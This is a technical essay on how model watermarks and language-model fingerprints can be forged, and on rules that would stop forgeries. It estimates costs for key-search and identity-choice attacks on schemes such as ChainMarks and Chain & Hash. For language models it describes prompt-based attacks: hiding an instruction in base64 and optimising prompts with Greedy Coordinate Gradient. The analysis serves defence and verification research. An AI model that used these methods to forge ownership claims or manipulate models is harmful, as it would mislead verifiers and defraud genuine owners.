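For the experiments, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and added two triggers to every batch of 100, as Adi and colleagues had done. Accuracy went from 90.88% to 90.57% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.73% to 73.34% on CIFAR-100. They then compared the owner's triggers with those of a forger who had chosen a different starting image and followed the same procedure. These are averages over five runs:

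| Image set | Triggers | Owner's matches | Forger's matches | Matches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38 | 38 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The forger did about as well as chance. *Secure neural network watermarking protocol against forging attack* also charts a test with trigger sets of up to 400 images. The model's accuracy on ordinary images held up, and the forged sets stayed far below the threshold.

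These results confirm the formula for a forger who tries only one key. Zhu and colleagues say that an attacker can't find a passing set "through random testing", but that claim rests on the formula, since their forger didn't search for a good key.

The strict threshold could also hurt the owner. When Adi and colleagues retrained their model on different photographs, only 72% of their triggers still matched. At that rate, about 27 of 38 triggers would match and the owner's claim would fail. Zhu and colleagues' triggers held up better. All of them survived 60 passes of retraining on the original training data, and when a second trigger set was trained into the models, only one of the owner's triggers failed across five runs. A verifier could lower the threshold to 27 and still have 61 bits of rarity, so the strictness seems unnecessary.

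### Labels from a signature

*ChainMarks* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a chain of hashed images, but takes the labels from a different source. The owner picks a secret *seed key* K and applies a one-way function F repeatedly to generate the triggers in reverse order, starting with the last, B_L = F(K), and then computing each earlier one as Bᵢ₋₁ = F(Bᵢ). The images match the network's input size and look like noise.

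The labels encode the owner's digital signature. The signature is a string of bits, which the owner treats as one large number and writes in base C, where C is the number of classes. Each digit becomes the label of one trigger. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the labels are decimal digits. A 256-bit value gives about 78 labels for ten classes and 39 for a hundred.

Choi and colleagues suggest the hash of the owner's name as one possible signature, but anyone can compute that hash, so it is weaker than a real digital signature. With either kind of signature, the seed sets the images and the signature sets the labels, so the labels don't depend on the images. In Zhu and colleagues' protocol, each label comes from its own image.

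A toy version with four triggers and ten classes shows how the chain works. Suppose an image has four pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 9, so a four-digit number describes it. The function F squares that number, writes the result with eight digits, and keeps the middle four. F is far too weak for real use. The owner picks the seed 1234, and the signature is 7305.

| Trigger | Calculation | Image | Label |
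|---|---|---|---|
| B₄ | 1234² = 01**5227**56 | 5227 | 5 |
| B₃ | 5227² = 27**3215**29 | 3215 | 0 |
| B₂ | 3215² = 10**3362**25 | 3362 | 3 |
| B₁ | 3362² = 11**3030**44 | 3030 | 7 |

The owner trains the model to answer 7, 3, 0 and 5 to the images B₁ to B₄. Later, a thief retrains a copy, which answers 7, 3, 8 and 5. The owner gives the verifier the seed 1234 and the signature, and the verifier recomputes the table and counts three matches out of four. If the labels were random, at least three would match by luck about once in 270 tries, so a real chain has to be much longer. (With eight classes, the owner would write 7305 in base 8, as 16211, and need five triggers.)

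### Why gradients don't help

Suppose the four images belong to a forger who did not train the model. The forger's signature requires the label 3 for B₂, but the model outputs 8. With the weights, the forger can compute a gradient and may find that brightening the last pixel by one step, from 3362 to 3363, changes the output to 3. In a plain trigger set, this would complete the forgery.

The altered image no longer fits the chain, because the verifier computes B₂ from B₃ and gets 3362, not 3363. To repair the link, the forger would need an earlier image that F turns into 3363, which means running the hash function backwards. With the toy function, the forger could try all 10,000 numbers, but nobody can feasibly do this with SHA-256. The alteration also changes the next image. The square of 3363 is 11309769, so B₁ becomes 3097 instead of 3030, and the model may give it a different label.

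Gradients are useful when a small change to something the forger controls changes the model's scores slightly and predictably. Here the forger controls only the seed, and changing one bit of it replaces every image with unrelated noise. A gradient search can still produce an image that matches its label, but that image won't fit the chain. The forger therefore has to try new seeds, whose images fit the chain but match their labels only by luck.

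The owner could get the same protection without a chain by computing each image separately, hashing the key together with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. A forger couldn't adjust those images either. Choi and colleagues mention a similar construction, a block cipher in counter mode, as an alternative to hashing. The chain's extra benefit is that the owner can disclose it in parts, so unlike Adi and colleagues' secret list, it can serve in several disputes. In the toy example, the owner could reveal only B₂, from which the verifier can compute B₁. Nobody could compute B₃ or B₄ from B₂, so the owner could save them for another dispute. For a real CIFAR-10 model, Choi and colleagues suggest revealing 20 triggers at a time and requiring 14 matches.

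### How many matches are enough

Choi and colleagues set the threshold by measuring how the model responds to noise, because networks don't spread random images evenly over the labels. They fed ten million random images to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which gave 99.62% of them the same label and never used five of the ten labels. On CIFAR-100, the most common label was assigned to 94.33% of the images, and 49 of the hundred labels never appeared.

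This skew doesn't affect Zhu and colleagues' formula, because their labels come from a hash that makes all ten almost equally likely. In *ChainMarks*, the signature fixes the labels before anyone draws a seed, so on this CIFAR-10 model a trigger will almost always match if its assigned label is the one the model outputs most often, and almost never otherwise.

The threshold calculation therefore starts with an estimate of how often the model gives each label. The estimate has two phases, both of which use random sampling, or *Monte Carlo* simulation:

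1. Feed the model ten million random images and record the share that receives each label.
2. For the labels that never appeared, keep generating images until one of them does. Repeat this many times and average the number of images needed.

Averaged over 50 repetitions, the second phase took 11,531,629 extra images on CIFAR-100. The combined probability of the 49 missing labels is therefore about 1 in 11.5 million, or 8.67 × 10⁻⁸. Choi and colleagues reduce the other probabilities slightly so that the total is still 1.

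If pᵢ is the probability that a random image receives the label of trigger i, the number of matches M is the sum of L yes-or-no trials with different chances of success. Choi and colleagues approximate its distribution with a normal curve:

P(M ≥ m) ≈ Φ((L + 0.5 − μ)/σ) − Φ((m − 0.5 − μ)/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the mean μ is L/C, and σ is an upper estimate of the standard deviation, √Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The next table compares their results for 100 triggers on CIFAR-10 with the ordinary binomial calculation.

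| Matches out of 100 | Chance of at least that many, *ChainMarks* | Same chance, binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 12 | 0.0015 | 0.30 |
| 13 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.20 |
| 14 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.12 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that 14 matches out of 100 are enough to keep the probability of a false claim below 10⁻⁷. But by the binomial calculation, about one random key in eight would get at least 14 matches.

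The two columns differ so much because of the skew. If ten of the 100 labels belong to the class the model predicts most often, a random seed will match nearly all of those ten and hardly any others. The score then varies by only about half a match, compared with three matches for the binomial. But the mean of L/C assumes that every class is equally common among the labels. This is only roughly true of real signatures, and a claimant whose signature contains more labels from the most predicted class would start with a higher score.

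Even with ten labels per class, the normal curve underestimates the probability of high scores. To reach 14, a random seed has to match at least four triggers labelled with classes other than the favourite, and the model assigns only 0.38% of noise images to those classes combined. Adding up the possibilities directly gives a probability between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 7 × 10⁻⁸, roughly 20,000 times the figure in the table. The threshold of 14 still meets the target of 10⁻⁷, but only narrowly.

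The measurement also takes a lot of computation. Its two phases required about 587 million runs of the network on CIFAR-100, whereas training for 200 passes over 50,000 photographs takes ten million gradient computations, or about 20 million runs if each counts as two. A verifier would have to repeat the measurement for every disputed model, since the favourite label can differ between models. The first phase is probably enough in practice, because the second changes the other probabilities by less than one part in ten million.

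### What the experiments tested

Choi and colleagues compared *ChainMarks* with a scheme by Adi and colleagues and three by Zhang and others. Zhang's three schemes use different triggers: images with a fixed stamp ("content"), images with added noise ("noise") and pictures from an unrelated subject ("unrelated"). Marking a model with *ChainMarks* lowered its accuracy from 92.3% to 91.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.1% to 68.3% on CIFAR-100. All five schemes had a 100% match rate before any attack. Choi and colleagues then tried 17 attacks, 16 to remove the mark and one to forge a rival. The match rates below are averages over the attacks.

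| Scheme | Match rate after attacks, CIFAR-10 | Match rate after attacks, CIFAR-100 | Forging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ChainMarks* | 67% | 34% | Fails |
| Adi and colleagues | 69% | 37% | Succeeds |
| Content | 58% | 33% | Succeeds |
| Noise | 73% | 41% | Succeeds |
| Unrelated | 64% | 35% | Succeeds |

The forging attack, which Fan and colleagues introduced, adjusts noise on base images until the model returns randomly assigned labels. Choi and colleagues report only whether each scheme resisted it, not how many triggers the forger matched. Under the rules of *ChainMarks*, the attack was certain to fail, because the verifier generates the images from a seed and this attack doesn't give the forger a seed that produces the altered images.

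A forger who follows the format would try one seed after another and keep the best. Choi and colleagues discuss this attack but do not test it. They argue that the search would take an exponential number of tries, so their case against it depends on the threshold calculation. Their experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that the scheme stops a forger who uses gradients and ignores the format, which is narrower than the claim that it is "resistant to ambiguity attacks".

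Computing the triggers from a key didn't make them more durable either. On average, they survived slightly less often than the triggers of Adi and colleagues, and less often than the "noise" triggers. *ChainMarks* still withstood all but one of the 16 removal attacks. The exception was *transfer learning*, in which the thief starts from a network trained for another subject and trains it to copy the stolen one. All the other schemes failed against that attack too, and Adi and colleagues' scheme failed against one more, on CIFAR-10 only.

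This comparison depends on the thresholds. For *ChainMarks*, Choi and colleagues used the two-phase method. For the other four, they tested random trigger lists on 30 unmarked models and fitted a curve to the scores. They also allowed a lenient false-claim probability of 1%, at which they calculated that 12 matches out of 100 would be enough on CIFAR-10. After the removal attacks that *ChainMarks* survived, the probability that the remaining matches were a coincidence ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 0.006. At 0.006, the owner passes the 1% test but would fail the stricter 10⁻⁷ test that the threshold of 14 is meant to satisfy.

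Noise triggers are also easy for a thief's filter to spot, because they lie far from ordinary images. In Li, Wang and Zhu's filter test, noise scored 0.00, the worst possible result. Choi and colleagues chose noise for this distance from ordinary images, which should protect the triggers when a thief retrains the model on them. A hash function's output looks random by design, so triggers filled entirely with it will tend to be easy to spot too.

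### Patterns computed from an identity

A scheme can also use a key to compute a single pattern that the owner stamps on ordinary images. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* describes an early version. The owner signs a text containing an identifier and a timestamp, then hashes the signature with four functions. One sets a label, one sets the black and white pixels of a small square, and two set the square's position. The owner trains the model to ignore this pattern but to output the label when an image carries the inverse pattern, with black and white swapped. The verifier checks the signature, recomputes the pattern, and tests how the model responds to the pattern and its inverse.

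A square of 6 by 6 pixels on a 28 by 28 image with ten classes allows only about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ possible watermarks (combinations of pattern, position and label), or 48 bits. That is enough to keep two owners from getting the same watermark by accident, but it offers far less security than the signature or the hash functions.

Zhu and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a forger who can't easily produce evidence in this format can still present a trigger set in another scheme's format, leaving the ownership dispute unresolved. This seems right, and it applies equally to their own chain and to *ChainMarks*. If a verifier also accepts plain lists, a forger will submit a list of the model's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues therefore have an authority prescribe one protocol for everyone, which would exclude owners who marked their models differently before the rule took effect.

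Lv and colleagues propose a hashed pattern for their encoder watermark:

wm = Hash(info, key)

Here wm is the pattern, info identifies the owner, for example by name, and key is a secret. They argue that a forger has two options and both fail. The forger can use gradients to craft a patch that works, but must then find a meaningful identity and a key that hash to that exact patch. Or the forger can start with an identity and a random key, but the resulting pattern will probably have no special effect on the model, because nobody trained the model to respond to it.

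The first half of this argument is strong because inverting a hash function is hard. The second half depends on how often a random pattern would pass the ownership test. A formula can estimate that rate for a list of labelled triggers, but for a single pattern someone has to measure it. Lv and colleagues test whether the model's answers to stamped images cluster on one label much more than its answers to clean images do. They accept a claim if the clustering score is above 3, which they equate with at least 99.7% confidence. The highest score among 22 unmarked classifiers was 1.22, and the lowest among 22 marked ones was 3.67.

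Those experiments used fixed patterns, such as a small stamp for images and the letters "bbb" for text. Lv and colleagues suggest the hashed pattern but report no tests of it. Their successful counterfeit patch imitated Wu and others' watermark, which has no such rule, so it shows why a rule might be needed but not how well this one would work.

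## Do hash-derived trigger sets hold against a forger who adapts?

When a hash function computes the triggers or their labels, a forger can no longer fit evidence to the model by following gradients. The forger can still search by generating evidence under the scheme's rules, checking whether it passes, and trying again. The scheme's resistance then depends on how many tries this takes and which parts of the evidence the forger is allowed to vary.

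Published tests provide little evidence about forgers who adapt. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues had their forger search for a good key. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025), which ties a mark in a model's weights to a hash, reports that the mark resisted ten sets of random forgeries. But even if one random key in ten passed, all ten would fail about a third of the time. Nobody seems to have published a search attack on *ChainMarks* since it appeared in 2025. Estimates of how much computation such attacks need are therefore based on arithmetic from published thresholds and measurements rather than experiments.

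### Trying keys until one passes

If a random key passes with probability p, a forger needs to try about 1/p keys on average. The forger succeeds within 1/p keys 63% of the time and within 3/p keys 95% of the time. Choi and colleagues advise choosing p between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁶, so a forger would need between a hundred and a million keys on average. They ran their robustness tests at 10⁻².

Choi and colleagues choose p first and then lower the required number of matches to fit it, so the forger needs 1/p tries however long the chain is. Their claim that the search is exponential would hold if the required share of matches stayed the same as the chain grew.

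The reported training times give a rough idea of the computation required. Training on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes took two hours on one GTX 1080 graphics card. If each gradient computation counts as two runs of the network, the card can do about 2,800 runs a second. A chain of 100 triggers takes 100 runs per key.

| Chance that a random key passes | Keys needed on average | Network runs | Time on one card |
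|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² (used in the tests) | 100 | 10,000 | 4 seconds |
| 10⁻⁶ (strictest advised) | 1 million | 100 million | 10 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ (target for the 14-of-100 rule) | 10 million | 1 billion | 4 days |
| 2⁻⁸⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ years |

The last row is for comparison. Cryptographers long held that breaking a secure system should take at least 2⁸⁰ operations, and they now set the minimum higher. The strictest threshold that Choi and colleagues recommend corresponds to about 2²⁰ keys.

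A forger can also reuse images across keys. Each image in the chain is the hash of the one before, and Choi and colleagues put no limit on the size of the seed, so any image can serve as the seed for those that follow. The forger can compute one very long chain, run the model once on each image, and slide a window of 100 images along the chain. Each step gives a new valid key for one extra run instead of 100, so a million keys take about six minutes on the same card. At p = 10⁻², about 200 queries are enough, so even a forger without the weights can search for a key through the model's public interface. Collecting 100 of the model's mistakes takes more queries, about 1,600.

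Zhu and colleagues set a much stricter threshold. A random key passes their test with probability at most 10⁻³², so this kind of search is hopeless.

### Choosing an identity that suits the model

The forger may not need an unusual seed. In *ChainMarks*, the signature alone determines the labels, and the CIFAR-10 model that Choi and colleagues measured gives nearly all noise images the same label. A forger who finds a signature that encodes this label often enough could therefore pass with almost any seed.

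With ten classes, a random string of 100 labels contains the favourite class about ten times on average, and about 12% of strings contain it at least 14 times. If 14 matches out of 100 prove ownership, a forger with one of these strings passes with roughly 95% of seeds or more. Finding one would take about eight identities on average. If the rule required 12 matches, the threshold for a 1% false-claim rate, about 30% of strings would contain the favourite class often enough.

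A string that falls slightly short still helps. The table assumes the string's other labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes.

| Times the favourite appears among 100 labels | Share of random strings | Seeds needed to reach 14 matches |
|---|---|---|
| 14 or more | 12.4% | 1 or 2 |
| 13 | 7.4% | About 30 |
| 12 | 9.9% | About 1,600 |
| 11 | 12.0% | About 150,000 |
| 10 | 13.2% | About 20 million |

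In Choi and colleagues' scheme, one more match makes a coincidence far less likely, which they count as a strength. In their example, raising the required match rate from 11.23% to 12.04% lowers p from 0.05 to 0.005. This sensitivity also helps the forger, because each extra favourite in the string reduces the number of seeds the forger must try by a factor of roughly 50 to 130.

These figures depend on the model's answers to noise. Choi and colleagues expect marking to change the distribution of answers very little, because the triggers are few, but they report no measurements of a marked model. Training on 100 noise images with varied labels might make the most common answer less dominant. The forger can check this with a few hundred queries.

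Choi and colleagues also suggest that the owner of a CIFAR-10 model could reveal only 20 triggers and show 14 matches. This is much harder to exploit, because only about one string of 20 labels in 4.6 billion contains the favourite label at least 14 times. But the forger can search for such a string without running the model. If the signature is just a hash of the owner's name, which Choi and colleagues allow, the forger can vary the spelling, the address or a reference number. At a billion hashes a second, the search takes about five seconds. With real digital signatures, at 50,000 a second, it takes about a day. The forger then needs one or two seeds and a few dozen queries to complete the forgery.

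Requiring 70 matches out of 100 would stop this search, because the chance that a random string contains the favourite at least 70 times is about 2⁻¹⁵².

All this assumes that the claimant can vary the identity text or the signature. If each claimant instead has one registered identity, which produces one string of labels, the 14-of-20 rule becomes safe on this model. A typical string contains the model's favourite label twice, so the forger would need 12 matches on labels that the model hardly ever gives to noise. Registration protects the 14-of-100 rule much less. One forger in eight would still have a string with at least 14 favourites by chance, and more than half would have one with at least ten. Even in the last row of the table, the long-chain shortcut reduces the search to about two hours on the card, no longer than training the model took.

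The weakness comes from fixing the labels before the seed. If the verifier computed the labels from a hash of both the signature and the seed, every new seed would change them, and the forger couldn't reuse a good string. Each label would match with probability 1/10, whichever class the model predicts most often.

A model that gives most noise images the same label would still reduce the computation needed for each try. The forger could assume that every image gets that label and count how often the hash requires it, without running the network. The same applies to the protocol of Zhu and colleagues, which computes each label from its own image. At their threshold of 36 matches out of 38, the search needs about 2¹¹⁰ tries and remains infeasible. A threshold of 27 would help owners whose marks have faded, but the search would then take only about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ tries at roughly 100 hashes each.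 A million machines, each computing a billion hashes a second, would finish in about three days. Few forgers have such resources, but some valuable models might justify the expense.

### How the threshold sets the price

A forger only has to reach the verifier's threshold, even if the genuine owner scores far above it. In the strongest version of *ROSE*, where one hash of the whole list sets every label, Kallas and Furon measured 37 matches out of 40 on CIFAR-10, worth 110 bits. If the verifier accepts any claim above 20 bits, a forger needs only 16 matches. Kallas and Furon use 20 bits as an example when they discuss pruning, and they acknowledge that forging would then take only "dozens of millions of hash computations", which is a fraction of a second's work at a billion hashes per second.

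The next table gives the forger's work in bits for a jointly hashed list of 40 triggers. Each extra bit doubles the expected number of tries.

| Required matches out of 40 | 2 classes | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.1 | 20.7 | 70.8 |
| 24 | 2.9 | 46.2 | 123.8 |
| 33 | 15.5 | 86.5 | 195.2 |
| 40 | 40.0 | 132.9 | 265.8 |

The number of classes matters as much as the threshold. A classifier that separates spam from ordinary mail has only two labels, so a random label matches its output half the time. A forger then needs about 47,000 tries to get at least 33 matches out of 40. Matching all 40 takes about 2⁴⁰ tries, or 18 minutes at a billion tries a second. To reach 80 bits of security at the same match rate, the owner of a two-class model would need about 230 triggers.

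A verifier may want a low threshold because thieves can damage the watermark. When Lee and colleagues retrained models marked by the method of Adi and colleagues, 60% of the triggers still matched on CIFAR-10 and 26% on CIFAR-100. If a jointly hashed list of 40 triggers lost the same share of its matches, the verifier would have to accept 24 matches on CIFAR-10. That would leave 46 bits of security, which a forger making a billion tries a second could search in about 22 hours. On CIFAR-100, the threshold would be 10 matches, and the search would take under three minutes.

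The triggers in *ROSE* are mislabelled training photographs rather than abstract pictures, so fine-tuning may erase them at a different rate. It hardly affected them in Kallas and Furon's own tests, but those used a learning rate of 0.00001, which makes each change to the weights very small. Lee and colleagues used 0.0005 on CIFAR-10, though with a different training algorithm, so more aggressive fine-tuning might do more damage than the *ROSE* results suggest.

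Longer lists can resolve much of this conflict. Outside their extreme pruning tests, the largest loss Kallas and Furon measured on CIFAR-10 came from heavy JPEG compression of the incoming images, which reduced the match rate of a 128-trigger list to 57.8%. That rate still gives 131 bits. A verifier who required 77 matches out of 128, the same 60% as in the example above, would have about 143 bits instead of 46. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by at most 0.66 percentage points for the list lengths they tried, so a list of 128 seems acceptable there.

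It is harder to tell whether a safe threshold exists for *ChainMarks*. Choi and colleagues report an average match rate of 67% on CIFAR-10 after attacks. A threshold of 70 would reject a copy with that score. A threshold of 51 would accept it, and a forger would still need about 2⁸⁰ tries to find a suitable label string.

But for the attacks the scheme withstood, they report coincidence probabilities from 10⁻⁸ to 0.006. In their table for 100 triggers on CIFAR-10, those probabilities correspond to at most 14 matches, far below 67. They don't explain the difference. A threshold near 50 could protect many owners if the match rates are right. If the probabilities are right instead, a removal attack leaves so few matches that a forger can also reach any threshold the owner still can.

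### Patterns small enough to enumerate

When a scheme hashes an identity and a key into a single pattern, as Lv and colleagues propose, inverting the hash is hard only if there are too many possible patterns to try.

The text experiments used the pattern "bbb", one of only 17,576 strings of three lower-case letters. If the hash outputs a string of this kind, a forger can invert it by brute force. The forger chooses any string that works as a trigger, keeps their own name as the identity, and tries keys until the hash produces that string. This takes about 17,576 tries, which is well under a second of computing.

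Finding a working string is slower but feasible. Lv and colleagues needed about 38 seconds to check ownership of a film review classifier, so testing all 17,576 strings would take just under eight days on their machine. The search would find "bbb" and any other string that happened to work. The owner and the forger could then present the same pattern, each with a valid identity and key.

Images allow far more patterns. In one of Lv and colleagues' experiments, the pattern covered 1.56% of the picture, or a 4-by-4-pixel square on a CIFAR-sized image. There are 65,536 such patterns if each pixel is black or white, and 2³⁸⁴, too many to search, if each can take any of the usual 16.8 million colours. The older scheme in *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* allows about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ combinations of pattern, position and label. A forger who learned the owner's combination in an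 earlier dispute would need about that many signatures to reproduce it, which would take about 11 weeks at 50,000 signatures a second on each of 1,000 processor cores.

With a large pattern, the forger has to rely on a random one passing the test. Lv and colleagues didn't measure how often that happens. If the pass rate were 0.3%, as the 99.7% confidence of their test might suggest, about 330 keys would be enough. The real rate could be higher or much lower. Their 22 tests on unmarked classifiers were all negative, which is compatible with a pass rate of up to about 13%, but a forger would be trying patterns on a marked model.

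### Training a valid set into the copy

As with *ROSE*, a forger who controls the copy that the verifier tests can skip the search by training the copy on a trigger set that follows the rules. This works at any threshold, because a hash doesn't show when the model learned the triggers. Lv and colleagues reply that only the owner can produce a model with a single mark, but a forger can also produce one by first removing the owner's mark. The verifier then needs a dated commitment or a copy of the model that the forger had no chance to alter.

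### If the cryptography weakens

In all of these searches, the forger runs the hash function forwards, as the owner does, and doesn't need to break it. Replacing one good hash function with another therefore makes no difference. A forger who could run the hash function backwards would have much better options, such as starting from an image fitted to the model and working back to a seed.

Breaking SHA-256, which Choi and colleagues recommend for high-security uses, still seems far off. The function processes data in 64 steps. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* reports two inputs with the same output for a version cut to 31 steps, and describes the full function as far from threatened. Attacks published in 2026 reach more steps, but not all 64. Finding two inputs with the same output would also help a forger less than finding an input for a chosen output, which is harder.

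Digital signatures are a more immediate concern. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a newer signature scheme not yet in everyday use. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement reporting weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Antipov's *Мы знаем, как взломать интернет и биткоин. Но вам не скажем* (2026) points out that the companies have not disclosed which algorithms are affected or how much computation an attack would need.

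The joint statement excludes the post-quantum standards of the US institute NIST. One of these, SLH-DSA, is a new signature scheme built from hash functions. It can use SHA-256, so the statement also gives some reassurance about SHA-256.

A broken signature scheme would matter little to a forger who claims a model under their own name, since they can already sign whatever they like. It would matter more if it let them fake a timestamp service's signature, because they could then backdate a commitment without having to search for a key.

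### Rules to fix before a claim

A hash-derived trigger set can hold against an adaptive forger who doesn't retrain the model, but only if the verifier settles the following before anyone files a claim:

1. **The format.** The verifier should prescribe the scheme, the number of triggers, the hash function, and the way its output becomes images and labels. Any choice left to the claimant gives a forger more tries. With 1,000 permitted variants, for example, the forger's work could fall by up to 10 bits. The verifier should also fix the length of the seed, so that a forger can't reuse the images of one long chain as seeds.

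2. **The identity.** Each claimant should register one public key before the model exists, when nobody can know which label it will favour. A signature is a poor source of labels, because many signature schemes can produce a large number of valid signatures for the same text. The verifier could instead put the registered key itself into the hash and ask for a signature only to show that the claimant holds the matching private key.

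3. **What the labels depend on.** One hash should cover the identity, the secret seed and the complete list of triggers, so that changing anything redraws every label. The conversion to labels should make all classes equally likely. If the scheme uses a single pattern, the number of possible patterns has to be too large to search, and somebody has to measure how often random ones pass on marked models.

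4. **The threshold.** The verifier should set it by the work of forging, not just by the odds of an innocent coincidence. With 100 jointly hashed triggers, 80 bits requires 97 matches for two classes, 51 for ten and 24 for a hundred. Choi and colleagues recommend at least as many triggers as the square root of the number of classes, which is far too few. For ten classes that means four triggers, and a forger would get all four right after about 10,000 tries. If an owner reveals a chain in parts, each part has to meet the threshold by itself. Twenty triggers with ten classes can't reach 80 bits, since even a perfect score is worth only 66.

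5. **The date.** The owner should publish a commitment to the seed and identity before releasing the model or giving anyone else access to it. The verifier should reject later commitments even if every trigger matches, because a forger could have trained those answers into a stolen copy.

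## Can secret questions and answers for a language model be forged in the same way?

A language model writes text instead of choosing a label, so its owner uses secret prompts in place of trigger images. The owner trains the model to answer each prompt with an unusual reply, and later shows the prompts and replies as proof of ownership. Researchers usually call these pairs *fingerprints*, and many use the same word for pairs that an owner finds in a model without training it to produce them.

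Black-box evidence has already decided at least one dispute. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) cites Llama3-V, which its developers withdrew in 2024 after black-box comparisons showed that it was derived from another team's model without credit.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, show how ordinary a genuine pair can look. Their prompts are sentence openings of 16 *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To choose a reply, they rank the possible next tokens by probability, skip the most likely ones, which together account for 80% of the total probability, and pick at random from the next three. They then train the model to give that token. They added 24,576 such pairs to Llama-3.1-8B with little loss of ability. One prompt mentions majestic mountains and serene oceans,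 and the planted reply begins "and everything in between". A verifier could hardly tell this from something the model would have written anyway.

### Replies that nobody planted

A forger can send odd prompts to a stolen model, record the replies and present the list as secret questions and answers. If the model always picks the most likely next token, it should give the same replies in court. One scheme, EditMF, plants invented facts, such as the name of the hero of a novel that doesn't exist. A forger could ask an unmarked model the same kind of question and, if it answers with a name, claim to have planted that name.

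Prompts can also contain instructions, which makes forgery easier than with images. Almost any chatbot will reply "harbour" if the prompt ends with an instruction to do so. A verifier who reads the prompt will reject it, but the forger can disguise the instruction in base64, an encoding that turns text into random-looking characters. General-purpose models can often decode base64, and the prompt may not look suspicious because some honest owners also use random-looking prompts. Running the prompts on unrelated models should expose this trick, because the instruction would work on many of them.

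In *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026), the verifier checks whether the output begins with the secret reply. Nasery, Contente and colleagues also describe a looser rule, which accepts the reply anywhere in the output. This rule helps an owner when a thief has added filler, but it also lets a forger claim any of the hundreds of words and phrases in a long output as the secret reply.

A forger may also be able to reuse the owner's mark. In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich and Salem (2024) cut the secret prompt of a publicly released marked model down to a couple of tokens, and it still worked. They also generated 10,000 outputs from that model, and the planted reply appeared three times. They did this to show how a thief could find and filter out a mark, but a forger could instead pair the discovered reply with a new prompt and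 claim both.

### Prompts made to order

A forger who has the weights can also make a language model give a chosen reply. This is harder than with images, because words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can. The usual method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, tries them in the prompt, and keeps the one that most raises the probability of the wanted reply. It repeats this, without changing the weights, until the model gives that reply.

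Several honest schemes work this way. TRAP finds text that makes a model output a secret number, and ProFLingo finds text that makes it answer simple questions wrongly, for instance that the sun rises in the north. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, use multiple-choice questions and add text that moves the model from its normal answer to an unlikely one. They measure the change by the log-odds L of the target answer:

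margin = min(L with the added text, −L without it)

A margin of 2 means the target's probability was at most 12% before the change and at least 88% after it. Across four model families, a randomly chosen derivative of the protected model outscored a randomly chosen independent model 98.6% of the time, compared with 88.8% for ProFLingo and 79.3% for TRAP.

A thief who has the model's weights can follow the same recipe for secret questions and answers as for crafted images. Wu and colleagues don't consider false ownership claims, only a provider who hides a copy. The attackers in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) know the method and optimise their own prompts for 300 random pairs of tokens, which is most of what a counterfeit requires. But they use these prompts to try to escape detection, not to claim the model.

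Optimised prompts are often gibberish, and a verifier could refuse them. Nasery, Contente and colleagues scored prompts by *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is under a small language model. This separated 128 optimised prompts from real users' queries almost perfectly. They meant the filter as a way for thieves to block the owner's test, but a verifier could use it too. It would also reject prompts from honest owners who use random tokens, and it wouldn't stop a forger who collects replies to ordinary sentences.

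Language models are also built from a shared model more often than image classifiers are. Many products are retrained versions of a public model such as Llama, and Wu and colleagues designed their prompts to keep working after retraining. Someone could fit a list of questions and answers to the public model, publish a dated commitment to it, and then claim products that other people later build on that model. The date would be genuine and the products' replies would match the list. The verifier should therefore also test every list on the public model, where this counterfeit would match but a list planted in the later product should not.

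### Chain & Hash

Russinovich and Salem designed Chain & Hash to stop claimants from choosing replies to suit a model. It works as follows:

1. The owner writes a list Q of k questions. They can be sentences that customers are unlikely to type or strings of random tokens.
2. The owner writes a list T of 256 candidate replies, which can be words or phrases.
3. For each question qᵢ, the owner computes Hᵢ = Hash(qᵢ‖Q‖T), for example with SHA-256. One version also puts a secret key into the hash.
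4. The last byte of Hᵢ, a number from 0 to 255, picks the reply from T.
5. The owner trains the model on the resulting pairs, mixed with ordinary questions.
6. In a dispute, the verifier recomputes the replies and puts the questions to the model.

Every hash covers all the questions and candidates, so changing one question redraws every reply, as in the strongest version of *ROSE*. There are 256 candidates, one for each byte value, so each is equally likely to be selected. If the candidates don't overlap, a model's answer matches the selected reply with probability at most 1/256.

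The protection depends on how many matches the verifier requires. Russinovich and Salem count two matches as enough and mostly use ten questions. The next table uses the binomial formula.

| Questions | Required matches | Chance that a random set passes | Average tries for a forger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 65,536 |
| 10 | 2 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | About 1,500 |
| 10 | 3 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ | About 143,000 |
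| 10 | 5 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About 4.4 billion |
| 10 | 10 | 8.3 × 10⁻²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 2 | 0.059 | About 17 |

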